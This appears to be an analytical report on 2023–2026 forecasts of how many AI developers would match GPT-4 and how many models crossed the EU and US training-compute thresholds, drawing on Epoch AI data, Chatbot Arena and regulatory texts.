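# Forecasts of how many developers would match GPT-4, and what happened

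## What was being forecast: GPT-4, training compute and what counts as a match

In 2023 and 2024, companies, commentators, forecasters and governments predicted how many organizations would train an AI model as capable as GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released in March 2023. Some expected the cost of training to limit the number to a few very rich firms. Others expected such models to become common within a couple of years. Lawmakers in Washington and Brussels also wrote rules for models trained with more than a fixed amount of computation, which led to forecasts of how many models the rules would cover. These forecasts counted different things, even though they can seem to answer the same question, so a forecaster could be right about one count and badly wrong about another.

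### GPT-4 as the mark

GPT-4 is a neural network that OpenAI first trained to predict the next piece of text in a document and then adjusted using human feedback on its answers. It accepts text and images and produces text. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the results that made the model a reference point. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 academic and professional subjects, compared with 70.0% for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-3.5 and 70.7% for the best language model from outside the company. On a simulated US bar exam, GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 and GPT-3.5 scored 213, which OpenAI put at roughly the 90th and 10th percentiles of test takers. GPT-4 also beat the best earlier systems on six of seven academic benchmarks, even though some of those systems had been tuned for specific benchmarks.

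One organization was therefore well ahead of everyone else who had published results, and it had quantified the gap. That made it convenient for forecasters to ask who else would reach the same level, and when. Journalists used the same reference point. When EU negotiators reached a preliminary deal on AI regulation in December 2023, Deutsch (2023) presented the deal in terms of ChatGPT and GPT-4 in *Here's how the EU will regulate AI tools like OpenAI's ChatGPT*.

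"GPT-4-class" here means at least as capable as the original GPT-4 of March 2023, as measured by a stated test. The definition includes the date because OpenAI later sold GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5, and the standard would otherwise rise with each new model that used the name.

### Training compute and the two legal thresholds

OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, hardware and training compute, citing competition and safety, so anyone comparing rival models with GPT-4 by scale had to estimate its scale first.

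Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). FLOP/s, or FLOP per second, measures a machine's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an NVIDIA A100, a chip widely used for AI, which has a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s. Running at that speed for a week (604,800 seconds), it would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

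Epoch AI, a research organization that keeps a public database of AI models, estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. It based this estimate on the training hardware and the length of the run, and labels it low-precision. A single A100 chip running at peak speed would need about 110,000 weeks to do that much computation. Real training runs fall well short of peak speed, and *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) assumes 30 to 50% of peak when estimating costs. At that rate, a cluster of 20,000 A100s would need about 11 to 19 weeks.

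Regulators adopted training compute as a measure for practical reasons. Heim and Koessler point out that it correlates with capability, is easy to calculate, and can be known before a model exists, because the developer has to plan the training run. A compute threshold is a fixed amount of training compute above which a model is counted or regulated. Two such thresholds matter for the forecasts.

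The higher threshold comes from US Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. Companies developing a model with more than 10^26 operations had to notify the government, describe how they protected the model and share the results of safety tests. (For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23.) The order also set a hardware threshold in FLOP/s, which people confuse with the training threshold in FLOP. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), cloud providers had to report on clusters that exceeded 10^20 operations per second and had networking above 100 Gbit/s. A cluster running continuously at exactly that speed would reach 10^26 operations in a little under twelve days. A new administration revoked the order in January 2025, before the reporting rule was finished.

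*Article 51* of the EU AI Act sets the lower threshold. A general-purpose model that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and its provider has extra duties to test for and reduce large-scale risks. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's training compute was about twice the European threshold and a fifth of the American one.

Heim and Koessler explain the tenfold difference by what each government wanted its threshold to cover. In mid-2024 they put the largest training runs of the day at 10^25 to 10^26. The American threshold was above that range and meant for future models; as of July 2024 no developer had officially reported a model that large. The European threshold covered models that already existed. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers, describes 10^25 as a way to capture the most advanced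 models, which then came from "a handful of companies" and cost tens of millions of euros each to train. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) calls the American figure arbitrary. Heim and Koessler's explanation and this criticism both seem fair, since there was a reason to set a threshold just above every known model but no particular reason to choose 1.0 × 10^26 over 0.7 × 10^26 or 2 × 10^26.

Sources disagree about what to include in the total. The European Commission's *Recital 111*, part of the Act's preamble, includes fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and the generation of synthetic training data. Heim and Koessler would count only the main run, because fine-tuning usually adds around 1%, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of. The choice could determine whether a model at 9.5 × 10^24 reaches the 10^25 threshold, but it makes no difference for one at 3 × 10^25.

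### Three counts

Forecasters mostly had one of these quantities in mind, and often did not say which:

- developers with a GPT-4-class model, where a developer is an organization that trains its own base model, as opposed to one that adapts another's;
- models above a compute threshold;
- developers above a compute threshold, meaning those with at least one such model.

The number of models exceeds the number of developers because successful developers keep releasing models. A mid-2025 version of Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP has 33 entries, eight of them from OpenAI. A forecast of "about 30" could therefore be nearly right for models but far too high for developers.

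The first and third numbers differ for another reason. Algorithmic efficiency, or how little compute is needed to reach a given capability, improves over time, so a later developer may match GPT-4 with a smaller training run. Epoch AI's data contain a likely example. Qwen-2.5 72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which is below the European threshold, but Epoch AI's estimate based on its benchmark scores was 1.5 × 10^25, which is above it. Some of that gap may be estimation error.

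When developers publish too little to calculate training compute directly, Epoch AI infers it from the model's performance. It did this for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, estimating 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. When Epoch AI checked the method against models with known compute, the average error was a factor of 2.2, which is enough to put Claude 3 Opus below 10^25 FLOP. A count based on a compute threshold is therefore partly a count of capability, so agreement between the two is weaker confirmation than it would be if they were independent.

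Each count can also be cumulative or active. A cumulative count includes every developer that has ever reached the mark, even those that have since stopped training models, so it cannot fall. An active count includes only those of them that were still training their own models at the date in question. A prediction that the field would shrink to a few firms is about the active count, so a long list of past entrants does not refute it.

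Matching GPT-4 or reaching 10^25 FLOP is different from keeping up with the frontier, which moves. Heim and Koessler report that training compute had grown about fourfold a year since 2010, which makes the largest run sixteen times bigger after two years. By mid-2025 Epoch AI put Grok-3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, or 22 times GPT-4's training compute. A developer that only equalled GPT-4 that year was therefore far behind the frontier. The EU AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which is a moving standard, but uses a fixed compute threshold as a proxy. Heim and Koessler conclude that the threshold would have to move with the frontier, and Recital 111 describes it as an "initial threshold" to be adjusted later. A forecast of how many models the Act will cover is thus partly a forecast of whether and how the Commission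 will change the threshold.

### Testing for GPT-4-class capability

The number of developers counted as matching GPT-4 depends on which of three kinds of evidence is used, since no official body certifies a model as GPT-4-class.

The simplest test of a match is whether a model equals GPT-4's published benchmark scores, such as its 86.4% on MMLU. But developers usually test their own models under conditions they choose, and outsiders cannot inspect the training data. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-4's training data included part of the training set of GSM-8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, so its reported 92.0% on that benchmark is hard to compare with the score of a rival that did not train on those problems. The bar exam result is even less reliable as a standard, because GPT-4's percentile depends on the group it is compared with. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) recounts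 a reanalysis by Martinez, who placed GPT-4 at the 68th percentile of July test takers and the 45th of qualified attorneys.

A public preference leaderboard avoids self-reporting. On Chatbot Arena, as Rahman and colleagues describe it, a user chats with two models at once and picks the better response, and the site turns the votes into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. Under the standard Elo formula, a model rated R_A beats one rated R_B with probability 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)), so a lead of 50 points means winning about 57% of the time. A model then counts as GPT-4-class if it is rated above the original GPT-4. However, the ratings measure what people like on the prompts they bring, and everyday prompts do not separate models sharply. In OpenAI's own comparison, human raters preferred GPT-4's answer to GPT-3.5's on 70.2% of prompts. That corresponds to about 150 Elo points, a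 modest gap for two models that OpenAI had placed at opposite ends of the score range on the bar exam. When gaps are this small, a weaker model with a pleasant style can plausibly overtake a stronger one.

A combined index, such as Epoch's Capabilities Index, merges results from many benchmarks into a single scale, so a single leaked or badly run test doesn't decide the outcome. But a single number doesn't show how much a model's ability varies between tasks. GPT-4 scored near the top on the verbal section of the Graduate Record Examination but below the 5th percentile in competitive programming on the site Codeforces. A model with the opposite strengths could get the same index value. Whether it "matches GPT-4" then depends on which benchmarks the index includes and how they are weighted, which few users of the index will look at.

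### Hard cases

The definitions do most of their work at the edges. The table applies them to five situations that come up repeatedly.

| Case | GPT-4-class developer? | Model above 10^25 FLOP? | Developer above 10^25 FLOP? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A firm fine-tunes another's open-weight model | No | No new model | No |
| A firm trains its own small model on a stronger model's outputs | Yes, if it passes the test | Not on its own compute | Not on its own compute |
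| A firm trains a video model above 10^25 FLOP | No | Yes | Yes |
| A firm trains a large model and does not release it | Not until outsiders have evidence | Only once disclosed | Only once disclosed |
| A firm builds two models on one training run | Yes, once, if either passes | One, in principle | Yes, once |

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and thousands of firms adapt such models. Epoch AI does not count variants of Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B separately. EU practice is similar. In the questions and answers accompanying its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 2025), the European Commission explains that a firm modifying a model becomes a provider in its own right only if it uses more than a third of the original's training compute. For Llama 3.1-405B, trained with 3.8 × 10^25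 FLOP, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25. A firm that used that much compute on an adaptation would have crossed the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold with its own run anyway. There is even less reason to count products that only call another company's model, as the writing service Rytr did with GPT.

Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is a harder case to classify. The firm does train a model, and the result may well pass the capability test, so it belongs in the capability count even though much of its ability comes from another developer's spending. If only the firm's own training run counts, the model falls below the compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) notes that the Commission wants the compute of the original model included for distilled versions.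 This applies to a lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, which the Commission uses to decide whether a model is general-purpose. If the same accounting holds at 10^25, a distilled model that took little compute to train could land above that threshold.

Video models can be counted by training compute but not by whether they match GPT-4's capabilities, since they can't take text-based tests such as the bar exam. Epoch AI includes OpenAI's Sora and Google DeepMind's Veo 2 and Veo 3 in its compute count, but marks all three as speculative. It includes them because viewers preferred their output to that of Meta's Movie Gen, which was trained with slightly less than 10^25 FLOP. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, the Commission accepts text-to-video models as potentially general-purpose but excludes specialised systems such as weather-forecasting models.

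Unreleased models leave some uncertainty in every public count. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how many large models laboratories may have built without disclosing them. A regulator might know of more, since EU providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. Epoch AI's list is not limited to released models. It includes Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, with a preliminary estimate and a note that training was still under way.

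It can be unclear whether to count two models built on the same training run separately. The Commission treats different stages of a model's development as the same model. Epoch AI does much the same for fine-tuned variants, but it lists OpenAI's o1 and o3 separately while saying that both are probably built on an existing frontier model. Counting developers avoids this problem, which is a good reason to prefer it when a forecast allows the choice.

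### What makes a forecast scorable

A forecast can be scored if it names a unit, a date, a range and a source that settles it. Many of the best-known statements from 2023 and 2024 lack at least two of these. The Commission's remark that a handful of companies build the most advanced models, "although this may change in the future", has a loose unit and no date, and no outcome could contradict it. Rahman and colleagues did better in April 2024 when they wrote that the top models would pass 10^26 FLOP during 2024 if compute kept growing fourfold a year. Their forecast has a unit, a date and a condition, but no range.

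Forecasting platforms are designed to supply the missing parts, but finding a source to resolve a question can still be difficult. Metaculus' *How many FLOPS will be used to train GPT-4* (2022) opened in January 2022, more than a year before the model came out, and drew 43 forecasters before it resolved in October 2023. The unit was clear enough despite the ambiguous "FLOPS", but OpenAI had declined to publish the figure, so outside estimates were the only evidence.

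A forecast should give a range because a single number is almost always wrong, and it is hard to say how large an error is too large. A 90% interval is a range that the forecaster expects to contain the true value nine times in ten. If far fewer than nine in ten of a forecaster's intervals contain the true value, the forecaster was overconfident, even if the central guesses were good. A scorable version of the popular claim might be "By 31 December 2025, between 6 and 14 developers (90% interval) will have trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, according to Epoch AI's list." Alongside its 33 entries, Epoch AI had another 22 models that it believed were below the threshold but could not confidently rule out, so the forecaster also has to say in advance whether those count.

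## How many developers matched GPT-4, 2023 to 2026

At the end of 2023, OpenAI was the only developer with a GPT-4-class model that outsiders could try. By the end of 2024, there were 9 such developers on a benchmark index, and 18 organizations had passed GPT-4's level on a public leaderboard. The index count rose to 11 at the end of 2025 and 12 in June 2026. Most of the growth came in 2024, though its size depends heavily on the test used.

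The leaderboard figure comes from *Things we learned about LLMs in 2024*, by Simon Willison, a programmer who reviews the year in language models every 31 December. Willison (2024) counted 70 models from 18 organizations ranked above GPT-4-0314 on Chatbot Arena. GPT-4-0314 is the original GPT-4, which OpenAI released on 14 March 2023. The 18 organizations include OpenAI, whose later models had overtaken the original, so 17 were rivals.

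Epoch AI does not count developers, so the index figures are this report's own counts, based on the scores Epoch AI published for its Capabilities Index, with data to June 2026. A developer is counted from the date it released its first model scoring at least 125.82, the score of the March 2023 GPT-4. The counts are cumulative, and the counts for all four dates use the same 2026 scores, which nobody had at the time.

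| Date | Test | Number | Names | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | One reviewer's judgement of released models | 1 | OpenAI | Willison |
| End of 2023 | Epoch index, 125.8 or more | 1 | OpenAI | Own count from Epoch AI |
| End of 2024 | Ranked above GPT-4-0314 on Chatbot Arena | 18 | 01.AI, AI21 Labs, Alibaba, Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Mistral, NexusFlow, Nvidia, OpenAI, Princeton, Reka AI, Tencent, xAI, Zhipu AI | Willison |
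| End of 2024 | Epoch index, 125.8 or more | 9 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, Alibaba, xAI, Microsoft, DeepSeek | Own count from Epoch AI |
| End of 2025 | Epoch index, 125.8 or more | 11 | The same nine, Moonshot, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | Own count from Epoch AI |
| June 2026 | Epoch index, 125.8 or more | 12 | The same eleven, MiniMax | Own count from Epoch AI |

To build the index, Epoch AI fits a logistic curve to the results on each benchmark. In symbols, a model with capability C should score about

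1 / (1 + exp(−s(C − d)))

on a benchmark of difficulty d and slope s. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should get half marks, and a steep slope means that a small gain in capability raises the score a lot. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, from more than 50 benchmarks. It then sets the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 gets 150. The zero point means nothing, but a gap of ten points should represent the same difference in capability anywhere on the scale.

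A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score. That rule keeps out noisy estimates, but it can also leave a developer with a very good model out of the count. The index figures are therefore closer to a lower bound than to a best estimate.

### The end of 2023

By the end of 2023, at least eleven organizations besides OpenAI had produced a better language model than GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, according to Willison (2023) in *Stuff we figured out about AI in 2023*. They included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, Baidu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. A year earlier, by his account, only OpenAI had a generally useful model. None of the eleven had released a model better than GPT-4, and he was surprised that no one had surpassed it in almost a year.

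Epoch AI's scores support his claim. The best 2023 rival on the index is Claude Instant, Anthropic's small, cheap model, at 120.9. Anthropic's larger Claude 2 scores 119.4, and Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B scores 117.8. Differences of a point or two should be read with caution, since the smaller Anthropic model scores higher than the larger one. Epoch AI gives an uncertainty interval with each score, and no 2023 rival's interval reaches 125.8.

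Google was the only other candidate. It had announced Gemini Ultra in December with what Willison called "big claims", but outsiders could not yet use it. The total stays at one because an unreleased model does not count until outsiders have evidence that it matches GPT-4. Accepting developers' own claims would raise the total to two.

### The order of arrival

The next table lists the first model from each developer that reached GPT-4's score on the index. Dates are for the scored version, which sometimes came out after the model's launch.

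| Developer | First model at 125.8 or more | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 125.8 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | 29 February 2024 | 126.9 |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro (May version) | 14 May 2024 | 127.1 |
| Meta | Llama 3.1-405B | 23 July 2024 | 129.0 |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 2 | 24 July 2024 | 127.5 |
| Alibaba | Qwen2.5-72B | 19 September 2024 | 129.1 |
| xAI | Grok-2 (December version) | 12 December 2024 | 130.8 |
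| Microsoft | Phi-4 | 12 December 2024 | 131.0 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 | 26 December 2024 | 133.0 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2 | 12 July 2025 | 140.4 |
| Z.ai | GLM-4.6 | 30 September 2025 | 141.0 |
| MiniMax | MiniMax-M2.5 | 12 February 2026 | 147.2 |

The last three dates are too late, because a developer that first appears 15 or 20 points above the mark did not get there in one release. Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) was already on Willison's list at the end of 2024, nine months before its first score on the index. MiniMax released its M1 model in June 2025, but Epoch AI lists it without a score. The dates for the 2024 entrants are more believable, since most of them first scored within five points of GPT-4. xAI is the main exception, because it launched Grok-2 in August but Epoch AI scored a December version. By launch date, xAI would come before Alibaba.

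The two sources disagree about which model first rivalled GPT-4. Epoch AI names Claude 3 Opus and calculates that GPT-4 led for 352 days, counting to 29 February 2024, the date in Claude 3 Opus's version name. Epoch AI's own table gives its publication date as 4 March. Willison names Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which came out in mid-February. Epoch AI lists that February version but has no score for it, so its data cannot show which model was first. Either way, GPT-4 went about eleven and a half months without a rival. No later model has led the index for even a third as long. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest lead, at 98 days, and the median lead after GPT-4's was about seven weeks.

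Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 by one point, well within the uncertainty of both scores. In *It's been a big year, GPT-4! Ten birthday observations*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote that nobody had beaten GPT-4 decisively and that developers seemed to be converging on its level, which he took as a possible sign of a plateau. The observation was fair in March 2024, but by December o1 had scored 142.7, 17 points above GPT-4.

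The first open-weight model to match GPT-4 was Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, released on 23 July 2024, sixteen months after GPT-4. Mistral released the weights of Mistral Large 2 the next day, for non-commercial use only. Meta's licence also had restrictions. The first match with weights that Epoch AI classes as unrestricted was Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B in September.

Qwen2.5-72B was also the first model from a Chinese developer to reach the mark on the index. Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, released on 7 June 2024, scored 125.4, less than half a point short. Epoch AI warns that scores shift slightly whenever it refits the index with new data, and a shift of that size would make the date of the first Chinese match more than three months earlier. The first Chinese match on Chatbot Arena may have come earlier still, because 01.AI is on Willison's list and had released Yi-Large in May. Yi-Large has no score on the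 index.

In November 2024, Willison first ran a model he called GPT-4-class on his own laptop, a 2023 MacBook Pro with 64 GB of memory. The model was Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. In December he ran Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, which he also called GPT-4-class. He had thought that a model of GPT-4's quality needed a server with one or more graphics processors costing over $40,000 each.

The index supports only the second, Llama 3.3 70B, which was released on 6 December and scores 127.5. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B scores 119.0, though Epoch AI's figure is for the base model rather than the instruction-tuned version. Epoch AI cautions that a highly specialized model can score low despite being very good in its own field, and this one specializes in programming. Someone who mainly wants help with code, as Willison did, could reasonably put the date in November, but December is safer for general use. Microsoft's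 Phi-4 followed within a week, with 14 billion parameters, a fifth as many as Llama 3.3 70B.

A model that runs on a laptop may still have needed a data centre to train. Epoch AI estimates that Meta used about a third as much compute to train Llama 3.3 70B as OpenAI used to train GPT-4.

### How far the count moves with the test

Most of the gap between 9 and 18 at the end of 2024 comes from missing data rather than disagreement between the two tests. Eight developers pass both: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek. Ten more pass only on Chatbot Arena, and of those, only Amazon has a comparable model with a score on the index. Its Nova Pro scores 123.7, with an interval from 112.5 to 127.7, which is only weak evidence that the tests disagree.

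The other nine developers had no score for their best model at the time. For example, Epoch AI lists Cohere's Command R+ and 01.AI's Yi-Lightning but doesn't have enough benchmark results to score them. It scores a small Nvidia model from early 2024 but none of Nvidia's larger ones. Microsoft is the only developer in the index count that is missing from Willison's list, and it had released Phi-4 less than three weeks before he wrote the list.

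Willison's count of 18 organizations includes some that had adapted another company's model. Princeton and NexusFlow are fairly clear cases. Princeton's entry was a version of Google's Gemma 2 9B that university researchers had trained further on human preferences, and NexusFlow built its Athene models on Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Neither is a developer in the sense used here, so the Arena count falls to 16. Nvidia is less clear. Its best-known entry that autumn was an adapted Llama, but it stays in the count because it had trained its own 340-billion-parameter model earlier in the year.

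The Princeton model is also a reason to doubt the leaderboard. It is built on Gemma 2 9B, which scores 119.4 on Epoch AI's index, more than six points below GPT-4. Further training on preferences works well for making answers more pleasant to read, but poorly for adding knowledge. The researchers probably improved the model's style much more than its ability, and Arena voters probably rewarded them for it. Other small models on the list of 70 may have gained in the same way, though a developer with several models above the mark would keep its place without them.

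On the index, removing fine-tuned models changes nothing. All twelve developers got there with a base model of their own.

Distilled models are harder to exclude, because developers rarely disclose everything they trained on. Phi-4 is the clearest candidate on the index, since Microsoft trained it largely on text that other language models had written. Without it, the count at the end of 2024 would be eight. Phi-4 is also a doubtful case because its score of 131.0 puts it above the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and few people who used both would accept that as a general ranking. Epoch AI says there is some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimize harder for benchmarks, and Phi-4 looks like an example. It probably still belongs in the count, because it scores five points above GPT-4 and the definition allows distilled models that pass the test.

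OpenAI updated GPT-4 in June 2023, and the June version scores 121.7 on the index, four points lower than the March version. Using the June version as the threshold adds only Amazon to the count, but it considerably changes the order in which developers matched GPT-4. The first open-weight match becomes Meta's Llama 3-70B in April 2024, three months earlier than with the March threshold. The first Chinese match becomes DeepSeek-V2 in May 2024, instead of Qwen2.5-72B in September.

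Epoch AI's uncertainty interval for the March score runs from 121.4 to 133.4, so a developer at 127 or 129 may not really have passed it. A stricter rule would count only developers that scored above 133.4. This rule is crude because it ignores the uncertainty in the other developers' scores and requires more than a match, but it shows who was clearly ahead. At the end of 2024, only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google met it, and DeepSeek was a third of a point short.

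| Rule (own counts) | End of 2023 | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index score above GPT-4's interval (133.4) | 0 | 3 | 9 | 11 |
| Index score at least that of the March GPT-4 (125.8) | 1 | 9 | 11 | 12 |
| Index score at least that of the June GPT-4 (121.7) | 1 | 10 | 12 | 13 |
| Passed on the index or on Chatbot Arena, fine-tuners removed | 1 | 17 | 18 | 19 |

The bottom row starts from the 16 developers left on Willison's list and adds those that appear only on the index: Microsoft in 2024, Moonshot in 2025 and MiniMax in 2026. It is probably the best single estimate for a forecast about "how many developers will match GPT-4", because it doesn't leave out a firm just for lacking benchmark results. It is still likely to be too low for the later dates, since it has no leaderboard count after 2024. Xiaomi, for instance, released several large models between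 December 2025 and April 2026 that Epoch AI lists without scores, and the best of them very likely matches GPT-4, which dates from March 2023. The true figure for mid-2026 may well be above 20.

A forecast of "about ten by the end of 2024" would match the index count but fall well short of the leaderboard count. A forecast of two or three would be wrong by both counts and could be correct only under the strict rule in the top row. A forecast for the end of 2023 is much easier to score, since every version of the count is one or zero.

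### When the count stopped being informative

The count was useful for most of 2024, when only a few developers had passed GPT-4. By the end of that year it had lost most of its usefulness. GPT-4-0314 had dropped to around 70th place on Chatbot Arena, and Willison wrote that beating it, a huge deal in 2023, was now "an achievement that isn't even particularly notable".

In Epoch AI's table, the change comes at about the start of 2025. Fourteen organizations or groups released a scored model in 2024, and nine of them reached GPT-4's level. Of the other five, four had scores only for small models, of roughly 15 billion parameters or fewer, and the fifth was Amazon. No scored model released from January 2025 onwards falls below the original GPT-4. The lowest is Meta's Llama 4 Scout, at 130.5. GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest model in OpenAI's range that spring, scored 130.9.

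Selection explains some of this, because Epoch AI concentrates on models that might be near the frontier. Universities and small firms kept releasing weaker models, most of which have no score. But developers that were trying to compete almost always matched GPT-4 by then. The rise from 9 to 12 developers on the index after 2024 mostly reflects when Epoch AI had enough results to score Chinese firms' models, and is weak evidence of when those firms caught up. Attention had also moved to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Willison (2025) opened his next review, *2025*, with these models and noted that nearly every major laboratory now had them.

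In June 2026, only eight developers had a model that scored at least 150, the level of GPT-5 from August 2025: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. DeepSeek was a fraction of a point short. Only OpenAI and Anthropic were within five points of the top score, 161.3, held by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* opens by crediting "a handful of companies and research labs" with the most powerful systems. That is compatible with 19 or more developers having matched GPT-4, because by mid-2026 a developer could pass the GPT-4 mark and still be 35 points behind the leader, a wider gap than the one between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

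## How many models and developers passed 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly known models, from 12 developers, that each took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. The count above 10^26 FLOP is much less certain. xAI passed that threshold in February 2025 with Grok-3. By November 2026, the public evidence supported a minimum of two models, both from xAI, and a maximum of about nine developers. No government appears to have published a count for either threshold.

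### The 33 models above 10^25 FLOP

Epoch AI still publishes its list, but the newest models on it (Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Veo 3) were released in May 2025. Grok 4, which xAI released that July, is missing. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* dates its figure of "over 30" models to June 2025.

| Developer | Models | Which ones | High-precision estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.5, o1, o3, Sora | 0 |
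| Google | 6 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 1.5 Pro, 2.0 Pro and 2.5 Pro, Veo 2, Veo 3 | 0 |
| Anthropic | 5 | Claude 3 Opus, 3.5 Sonnet, 3.7 Sonnet, Sonnet 4, Opus 4 | 0 |
| Meta | 2 | Llama 3.1-405B, Llama 4 Behemoth | 2 |
| xAI | 2 | Grok-2, Grok-3 | 2 |
| Inflection | 2 | Inflection-2, Inflection-2.5 | 1 |
| Zhipu AI | 2 | GLM-4, GLM-4-Plus | 1 |
| Mistral | 2 | Mistral Large, Mistral Large 2 | 0 |
| ByteDance | 1 | Doubao-pro | 1 |
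| Huawei | 1 | Pangu Ultra | 1 |
| Nvidia | 1 | Nemotron-4 340B | 1 |
| Aramco | 1 | Metabrain | 0 |

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the three developers with the most models, account for 19 of the 33 models but none of the nine estimates Epoch AI labels high-precision. Those nine are for models whose developers disclosed the sizes of the model and its training data, the training compute itself, or, in xAI's case, a good deal about the hardware.

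The list includes 4 models announced by the end of 2023, 22 by the end of 2024 and 33 by the end of May 2025. The number of developers rose from 3 to 11 to 12 over the same period, with Huawei the only newcomer in 2025. Developers announced 18 of the models in 2024, or 1.5 a month, slightly below the "roughly two" that Epoch AI reports. At a pace between those two figures, the total would have reached about 60 by late 2026, but that is an extrapolation, and nobody has published the models' names.

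By the end of 2024, eleven developers had trained models above 10^25 FLOP, and nine had matched GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index. The two totals are close partly by luck, because only six developers are on both lists: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and xAI. Alibaba, Microsoft and DeepSeek matched GPT-4 but had no model on the compute list. ByteDance, Nvidia, Zhipu AI, Inflection and Aramco had models on the compute list but no index score at GPT-4's level.

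The count for a given date also rises in hindsight. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024), last updated that October, put only "a few models" above the European threshold. The later list includes nearly twenty that developers had announced by then. The wording may date from the database's launch in June 2024, but a forecaster who read it in October would still have got a count several times too low.

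### How Epoch AI built the list

Epoch AI focused on seven developers known to have enough chips for a training run of this size, and reviewed all their recent releases: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance. Microsoft has no model on the list. To find models from other developers, Epoch searched benchmark results and leaderboards for any that scored at least as well as the weakest of three models known to be above 10^25 FLOP (the original GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Gemini Ultra). For Chinese developers, it used two China-focused leaderboards and a lower threshold, examining every model that beat ones known to be just under 10^25 FLOP, such as 01.AI's Yi-Lightning. It also checked the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share open-weight models.

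Searching by score would miss a mediocre model trained with 10^25 FLOP unless its developer disclosed the amount of compute, which it would have little reason to do. Such models are probably rare, since a training run of this size costs tens of millions of dollars.

The only non-language models on the list were video models. Epoch AI found no image generator near the threshold. Stable Diffusion 3, its reference point for that field, took less than 10^23 FLOP to train. Its search also found no disclosed audio, biology or game-playing models at this scale.

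Having found a candidate, Epoch AI had to estimate its training compute. This is easiest when the developer has disclosed the number of parameters and the amount of training data. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word): two to compute the model's prediction, and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. With N parameters and D tokens, the total is

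C ≈ 6 × N × D

Huawei's Pangu Ultra has 135 billion parameters and was trained on 13.2 trillion tokens, which gives 1.07 × 10^25 FLOP.

When only the hardware is known, Epoch AI estimates training compute from the number of chips, the share of peak speed they reached and how long they ran. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article from autumn 2025, cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. Running at peak speed for that long, the chips would have performed about 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 implies that they averaged about a third of their peak speed.

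Epoch AI based some of its estimates on training costs. For Mistral Large, it divided the known training cost by the price that Scaleway, a French cloud provider, charged for chips. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it had only comments from Anthropic suggesting a cost of "a few tens of millions of dollars". It converted those into a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP and listed the model at 3.4 × 10^25, close to the geometric mean. Even the low end of that range is just above the 10^25 threshold, so the model's place on the list is more certain than the estimate of its compute.

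Eight entries have no compute figure: GPT-4.1, o1, o3, Gemini 2.0 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the three video models. Epoch AI included them because they performed well and their developers had enough chips. That argument is reasonable for OpenAI and Google but would be weak for a smaller firm.

### What benchmark scores can and cannot establish

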